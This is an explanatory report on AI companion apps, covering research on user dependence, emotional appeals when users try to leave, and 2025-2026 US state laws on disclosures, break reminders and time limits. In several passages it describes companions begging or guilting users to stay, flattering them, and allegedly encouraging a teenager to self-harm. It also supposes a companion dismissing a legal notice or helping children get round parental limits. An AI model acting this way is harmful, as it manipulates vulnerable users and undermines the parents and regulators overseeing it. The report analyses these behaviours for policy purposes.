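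De Freitas proposed in 2026 that AI companions would be harder to resist. People seek comfort from those they are attached to, but they also want to look after someone who seems distressed. A companion that begs its user to stay appeals to both motives, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who seems to need help. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable because they have fewer others to care for.

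Researchers have yet to test the proposal's two predictions, that appeals work better on people who are more attached to their companion and that people who feel responsible for a companion withdraw more from other people. The 2025 results offer little support for the proposal. Guilt did not explain why people stayed, and "I need you!" held them for the shortest time of the five appeals. But 15 minutes is probably too short for anyone to feel responsible for a chatbot, so the experiment was not a fair test of the idea.

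### Evidence of dependence

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known trial of longer use (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one mode (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

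Participants used the chatbot for an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice, about 40% more than with text. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, this is good evidence that a more engaging design can increase use.

The evidence on dependence is weaker. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation. Someone whose month went badly might have talked to the chatbot more and also ended up lonelier.

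After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people with the engaging voice were on average less dependent on the chatbot than people with text, but the advantages of voice shrank with heavier daily use. This comparison does not show the voice's overall effect, because the voice increased the time people spent with the chatbot. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks of use made people more or less lonely than they would have been otherwise.

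The trial also provides little evidence about heavy users of companion apps. Average use was about five minutes a day, compared with the 93 minutes that Public Citizen reports for Character.AI. Most participants had never used a companion app.

Reddit posts give a better picture of heavy use but cannot show how common it is. Shen and colleagues searched 14 forums for posts and comments about chatbot addiction and analysed 334 in which people described their own addiction. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, 32% conflict with work, school or other activities, and 23% failed attempts to cut back.

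The researchers classed 125 cases as immersion in fictional role-play, 86 as attachment to a companion, and 13 as compulsive searching for information. A warning about falling in love with a chatbot would therefore seem irrelevant to many of the people who say they cannot stop.

Thirteen people found it helpful to cut down or stop using the chatbot, for instance by deleting the app, and 15 did not. Substitutes may work better if they match what the person was getting from the chatbot. Writing, gaming and other hobbies seemed to help role-players. Spending time with real people helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players. These numbers are far too small to guide treatment, but people may need something to replace the chatbot as well as a reason to stop.

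In a larger study, *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to find 8,207 descriptions of interactions with companions. They then used the model to identify benefits, harms and signs of addiction. The most common finding was that people used companions to change their mood, which the model identified in 38% of interactions with companions that acted as romantic partners. Disruption to daily life was more common with companions that acted as coaches, at 25%.

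The signs of addiction are loosely defined. The researchers count two signs in a user who sends a companion a picture of a burrito and is then blushing and distracted at work, although this could equally describe a new human relationship. Using something to feel better is also not a problem in itself, since people use music and friends that way.

Both studies rely on what users choose to post. People seldom write about an uneventful chat, and Shen and colleagues selected posts in which people said they were addicted. The posts show that some users feel unable to stop, and they describe what that is like, but finding out how many users feel this way would require a survey.

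### What users already know

Nearly all adult users presumably know that their companion is an AI. The apps advertise this, users often choose or design the character themselves, and one community that Agarwal and colleagues studied is called MyBoyfriendIsAI.

This knowledge does not stop people from responding socially. The participants who said goodbye to Jessie knew they were talking to an AI companion. Even so, among those who kept talking and whose conversations the researchers read, 43% replied politely. One reassured Jessie after it said it feared being left alone. Users can also know that a companion is an AI and still believe it has feelings. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who thought the chatbot shared their emotions tended to be more dependent on it.

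Many people also know about the hazard. Pew's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) finds that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. They are also the most likely to get emotional support from chatbots, and one in five adults under 30 do so (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). The pessimists and the users may be different people, but many young adults clearly still use chatbots for support despite their age group's pessimism.

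Some people keep using AI companions even though they recognize the risk of dependence. In November 2025, Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 adults who had used companions for four months to five years. One current user called emotional dependence on ChatGPT their biggest concern and added, "I am not blind. I see that I am." Another current user, who supports AI in general, urged the researchers to treat addiction as a harm in its own right and warned of "catastrophic emotional consequences" if a platform closed.

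Together, users describe all four kinds of awareness. The two people above recognized the harm, the addiction and their own dependence. Others understood the design. A Reddit user in Shen and colleagues' study called Character.AI's deletion message manipulative and said the company knew its app was addictive. Another user knew their companion was not real and sometimes cried over the time they had spent on it, but was too used to it to stop.

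Some of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed used this knowledge to set rules for themselves. One reminded himself that he was talking to a language model and checked that he could always stop using it. Another withheld their real name and personal details. These rules may limit the harm without reducing use, much as some people who know about fentanyl take precautions instead of giving up pills.

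Eom and colleagues conclude that recognizing a risk does not end engagement. That is true of the people they interviewed, but they recruited in communities for companion users, where people who had learned of the risks and left would be hard to find. The interviews therefore show that someone can understand the danger and carry on, but not how many others understood it and stopped, or never started.

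Awareness did change which product some participants used. One deleted a companion on the app Nomi.AI after it kept bringing up a sexual fetish, and another left the same app because its developers were hostile to complaints. Both had found a specific fault in one product, and other companions were available.

### Users who report a benefit

Many users do not see their companion as a problem, and evidence supports some of them. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, mainly because people felt heard. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. A six-week trial found that students given a wellness companion had better well-being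 than students not given one.

In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether those thoughts would have stopped anyway. Public Citizen describes 11 suicides that it attributes to companions and similar products, but accepts that the evidence of benefit should not be dismissed.

Several people Eom and colleagues interviewed objected to being treated as patients. One had plenty of friends and healthy relationships, and was bothered by the assumption that companion users cannot get along with people. Another disliked when others assumed they had a disorder and needed rescuing. Those who had faced ridicule or threats had learned to hide their use, which made it harder to talk through doubts with friends. A warning that implies users are lonely or ill could add to that secrecy.

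Heavy use of a companion is not necessarily overuse if the user values the time. Allcott and colleagues separated the hours that users value from the hours they regret for social media, but none of these studies does so for companions. Nobody can yet say, therefore, how much companion use a successful warning should prevent.

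## Disclosures, break reminders and limits for AI companions

American states began regulating AI companions before anyone had measured how much of their use is unwanted. The first laws relied mainly on disclosures telling users that they are talking to an AI. Laws passed in 2026 also limit how long children can chat and what a companion may say to them.

### What the first laws tell users

New York's disclosure law took effect on November 5, 2025 and covers users of all ages. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires companies to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, but no more than once a day. Companies must also repeat the notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. Those that break the law face fines of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue them under it, according to Manatt's *New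 York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

California's SB 243, also passed in 2025, directs its reminders at children. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the law requires a company that knows a user is a minor to disclose that the chatbot is an AI. At least every three hours, the company must also remind the user that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

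The three-hour interval is so long that someone who spent 93 minutes a day with a companion, the figure Public Citizen gives for Character.AI, would never see California's break reminder and would see only the opening notice in New York. A teenager who chatted for five hours without stopping would see one break reminder.

Twelve states had passed laws on AI companions by September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Some require the disclosure only at the start, while others require repeated notices. Ten of the laws add protections for minors, generally including parental controls and measures against emotional manipulation. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already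 in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

### From notices to limits

The newest laws in California and New York restrict the product itself.

| Law | Who it protects | Main requirement | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's disclosure law | All users | A notice at the start and every three hours | November 5, 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Known minors | A break reminder and a notice every three hours | January 1, 2026 |
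| New York's S9051B | Under-18s | A ban on 12 "unsafe" features | January 1, 2027 |
| California's SB 1119 | Under-18s | Default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day | July 1, 2027 |

SB 1119 is the chatbot law that Newsom signed alongside the ban on addictive social media features. Besides the time limits, the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to switch off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations by default. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

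The two-hour daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child who uses chatbots from two companies could chat for four hours a day. The law's definitions do not say how long a break must last before a new session can begin. A child who chats for 93 minutes a day might have to stop once but would never reach the daily limit.

SB 1119 also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging breaks, telling children to return often, or encouraging children to hide their use. These rules would cover many of the appeals that companions make when users say goodbye.

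TechNet, an industry group, complained that an earlier draft of SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243. The final version replaces SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder, with usage reminders and periodic notices that start in July 2027. California laws generally take effect on January 1 unless they specify another date, as *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) explains, so the old reminder appears to lapse six months before its replacement begins.

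New York's S9051B, signed on October 28, 2026, sets no time limit but changes the product more. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that it is human or has emotions, implying that the two have a relationship, making emotional appeals, or flattering the minor. The chatbot also may not use personal information that the minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. A chatbot that follows these rules will hardly be a companion. Companies must check users' ages before offering these features to anyone, and face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

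Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, sees the law as part of a move from basic disclosures to rules on design. But she told the Associated Press that some of its terms are vague, which raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)). For example, a chatbot that congratulates a teenager on an exam result might be encouraging or flattering them.

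The law will also change companions that some teenagers already use. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was disappointed when a companion stopped sending affectionate messages, gifts and poems. A teenager whose companion suddenly becomes impersonal in January may feel a similar loss. That is a reason to warn users and their parents before the change, though not a decisive objection to the law.

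### The argument against reminders

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding users a chatbot is not human may fail to prevent dependence and could harm some of the people who depend on companions most. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the paper, and Higley (2026) interviews Campos-Castillo about it in *Ask the expert*.

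**Users already know.** Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite several studies in which people who felt close to a chatbot knew it was not human. This premise has the most data behind it, and the interviews and forum posts described earlier support it. But those studies cover only people who became attached, and they did not test what happens when a notice reminds them that the chatbot is not human.

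**Knowing that a chatbot is not human can encourage people to confide in it.** Campos-Castillo argues that people tell chatbots personal things partly because a machine will not judge them or gossip about them. Confiding then makes them feel closer to the chatbot, as it does between people. On this view, reminders that a chatbot is not human, which are meant to weaken attachment, could strengthen it.

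The evidence for this premise is mixed. Students in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) described chatbots as a safe place to share their feelings. The review *From robots to chatbots* includes a study of counselling sessions in which people disclosed less to a chatbot with a visual cue, one of several features meant to make it seem human. But *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes experiments in which people worried less about privacy and were more willing to share personal information when a chatbot seemed more human. If that is the usual pattern, reminding people that a chatbot isn't human might make them confide less.

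**Reminders may distress isolated people.** Laestadius and Campos-Castillo point to research on people who get comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is not human. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else. This is evidence that the thought of confiding in an AI can hurt, but the participant had it without a mandatory notice. It is unknown whether notices make such thoughts more frequent or more painful.

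Campos-Castillo also suggests that a reminder could lead a vulnerable person to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. In a final message, a young person who died by suicide had expressed a wish to join a chatbot. That justifies caution, but there is no evidence that a reminder caused the death. She acknowledges that it is unclear whether such ideas led to risky chatbot use or other problems caused both.

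The first two premises are also in tension. If users already know that a companion is an AI, a notice can make them confide more only by bringing that fact to mind. But the reminder might also interrupt the feeling of talking to a person, as the notice's supporters intend.

### Replies and better timing

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025), New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accepts that users know a companion is AI, but says they start treating it like a human anyway and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached. New York's announcement of the law, reposted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, similarly describes the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use".

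This is a reasonable reply, since the gambling pop-ups that interrupted play also did more than give players new information. But if the interruption is what helps, the notice may not need to say that the companion isn't human. A short pause and an offer to stop would also interrupt the conversation, with less risk of making a lonely user feel worse. California's SB 243 combines a break reminder with a disclosure, and most of Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objections apply only to the disclosure.

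Disclosure may be more informative for young children, who may be less sure what a chatbot is. Most of the evidence that users know they are talking to a chatbot comes from adults and older teenagers. Disclosure can also be justified as honesty, whether or not it reduces use, because someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person should be told the truth.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on "when reminders should be sent and when they should be paused", not an end to reminders. They suspect that a reminder does less harm during a light conversation than when someone has turned to the chatbot because they feel alone. A three-hour timer sends reminders in both situations. SB 1119 sets no fixed interval for its periodic notices, so companies in California will have some freedom to time them better.

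Another California bill tied the interruption to what the user says. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) describes a proposal under which a chatbot would respond to a credible statement about self-harm or harming others with a warning and a crisis line. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The interruption would come when the danger is greatest, but it would also take away the companion when the user is most distressed. To reduce that risk, the proposed message would acknowledge the user's distress and include direct links to a counsellor.

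Pausing ordinary reminders during emotional conversations has a drawback too, because those conversations may be the ones that build attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who had emotional conversations with an AI relied on it more than people who discussed politics with it. The gap grew from 7.2 percentage points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A company that could postpone reminders whenever a conversation became emotional might rarely show them to its most attached users.

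As a compromise, the app could show the notice after an emotional conversation or when the user says goodbye. By then the user already wants to leave, so the app would only have to make leaving easy.

### What experiments have tested

A search found no experiments that measured companion use or attachment after a disclosure, a warning or a break reminder. Campos-Castillo likewise says there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, recommends new legislation but acknowledges that it would involve "untested policy solutions".

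The closest evidence is on notices that a chatbot can make mistakes. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports on a review that found these notices had weak and mixed effects. A user may believe such a notice and still not check the answer. Checking an answer is very different from ending a conversation with a companion, but both require people to act on something they already accept.

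Experiments have also tested chatbot design. The study of emotional and political conversations varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with its users. Relationship-seeking AI increased every measure of attachment, including how much people relied on it and how comfortable they felt sharing personal information. This is better evidence for restricting design than any available for notices, although the study measured attachment rather than unwanted use.

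Attachment was strongest when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking. A law that removed only the most intensely relationship-seeking behaviour could therefore leave companions at the level that creates the strongest attachment, or even push them toward it. New York's ban on implying any relationship avoids this problem, but it also removes what many users value.

Another trial suggests that companions do not hook everyone who tries them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to chat with a companion or play word games daily for three weeks. In a survey four weeks later, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group (22%) said they had continued after the study ended, compared with 40 of 65 in the word game group (62%). These participants had not chosen to use a companion, so the result is weak evidence about people who seek one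 out. But it suggests that a trial of notices should recruit people who already use companions heavily, because a general sample might have little unwanted use to reduce.

Such a trial could randomly assign users to one of four groups:

- no notice
- a disclosure that the companion is an AI
- a suggestion to take a break
- a blank pause of the same length

Comparing the pause with the two messages would show whether the words matter. The researchers would need to log use across several apps and measure attachment and distress. They would also need separate results for isolated users and a plan for helping anyone in crisis. The logs should cover several weeks, since users may learn to dismiss a notice they see every day.

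Companies could run this trial easily, since Chai has already tested changes to its chatbot on groups of users. New York law entitles every user there to a notice, so companies could not put New Yorkers in the group that gets none, but they could still vary the notice's wording. If companies share their data, researchers could also compare use in different states before and after the nine laws take effect in 2027.

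SB 1119 requires companies to test, by January 2028, whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests will show whether people notice a reminder or can change a time limit, but not whether they chat less. The safety audits that companies give the state's Attorney General are confidential under the law, so outside researchers may learn little from them.

### Critics of warnings and time limits

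The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes mandatory warnings and government time limits. In ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Alex Ambrose argues that chatbot warnings will become like cookie banners, which most people click through without reading, and that children do not always understand warnings. Her alternatives include better parental controls, digital literacy lessons and more research.

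The comparison with cookie banners is plausible for a notice that appears every day, but less so for one that appears after three hours, which most users will rarely see. Neither Ambrose nor supporters of the notices have a trial of companion notices to back their predictions. Digital literacy lessons also rely on awareness, so they need the same kind of trial.

Ambrose objects that time limits set by the government undermine parents, require more age checks, and may violate the First Amendment. Children can also get around limits by opening several accounts or borrowing someone else's. These objections are stronger against a fixed limit than against California's, which parents can change. Ambrose also wants parents to be able to set time limits, so the disagreement is largely about the default. If parents do nothing, their child has a two-hour limit under California's approach and no limit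 under hers.

She also rejects comparisons with cigarettes. Every cigarette contains harmful chemicals, while chatbots vary, and research has not shown that they cause harm on a similar scale. This is a fair criticism of a single warning for all chatbots. This variation is also a reason to regulate particular features, such as appeals to users to stay, because an app without them would have little to change. Ambrose opposes some of those rules too. She argues that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, is hard to define and that users prefer it. But people can later regret what they prefer in the moment, so their preference does not settle whether a companion should flatter them.

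ITIF and JCOTS disagree about which products a law should cover. ITIF wants lawmakers to separate companions from general-purpose chatbots to avoid burdening products that pose little risk of dependence. JCOTS considers the distinction unhelpful because people also form relationships with general-purpose chatbots and because the risks come from the underlying technology and design. JCOTS's approach would protect someone who treats ChatGPT as a partner, but it would also put more restrictions on people who use it for work.

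### How far the evidence on other products applies

Evidence about one product applies better to another when people use and quit both for similar reasons. The table compares AI companions with three products that researchers have studied more. Many entries for companions rely on interviews, forum posts or inference.

| | Cigarettes | Gambling | Social media | AI companions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
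| Visibility of harm | Proven, but disease can take decades | Losses show up immediately | Lost time is visible; harm to mental health is disputed | Comfort is immediate; dependence may be hard to notice |
| Substitutes | Nicotine medication, smokeless tobacco | Other games and unlicensed sites | Other apps | Other chatbots, though without the shared history |
| Social pressure | Often to quit | Varies, but people can play alone | Often to stay | Little to stay; stigma can lead people to hide their use |
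| Ease of blocking | Hard to block for oneself; laws restrict where people smoke | Self-exclusion, software and bank blocks, all with gaps | Limits and delays help willing users | Companion apps are easy to block; general-purpose chatbots are harder to give up |
| Can the product answer the warning? | No | Not usually, though the company designs the screen | Indirectly, through the next post | Yes, in conversation |

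Dependence on a companion is hard to notice, so users may think a general warning doesn't apply to them. The Norwegian gamblers who reduced their losses had heard how much they personally had spent. A companion app could tell users how many hours they had chatted that month, or how often they had chatted past midnight. But an hour of chatting is not a loss in the way that gambled money is, and some users would consider it time well spent.

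Substitutes for an AI companion matter most for people who have nobody else to talk to. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) identified 53 topics in Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, including companions as an always available source of emotional support and as a replacement for other people. A time limit may send one teenager back to friends and leave another with no one to talk to that evening. The few Reddit users who found that time with real people helped them quit presumably had people to spend it with.

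AI companions put less social pressure on users to stay than social media does, because someone who stops using one leaves no group of friends behind. Personal time limits should therefore be easier to keep, and there is less reason to require everyone to quit together. The user may still feel guilty about abandoning the companion.

Blocking a companion app should work about as well as blocking Instagram, but many people use a general-purpose chatbot both for company and for other tasks. California's definition of a companion chatbot can include these chatbots. A 16-year-old who spends two hours on homework with ChatGPT could therefore reach the daily limit without having a personal conversation. A tool that restricted only personal conversations would avoid this, but it would have to monitor what the user says.

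The greatest difference is that a companion, unlike a cigarette, can talk about its own warning. A user who has just read a notice can ask the companion itself whether their relationship is real. It might confirm the notice, or it might say that the message is only a legal requirement and that nothing between them has changed. No one has measured how often companions give either reply, but this could be measured with an audit like the one of farewell messages.

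The same problem could arise when parents set limits. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a 17-year-old in Texas whose parents tried to restrict his time with a chatbot that had allegedly encouraged him to harm himself. SB 1119 addresses this risk with rules against chatbots discouraging breaks or helping children evade parental controls, but these rules cover only users under 18.

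A companion could also make a warning more effective. Telephone calls reduced the Norwegian gamblers' losses more than letters did, perhaps because a caller can respond to what the person says. A companion could ask why someone is still awake at 2 am, suggest a friend to call the next day, and say goodnight. Companies that earn more from longer sessions have little financial reason to design a companion that does this.
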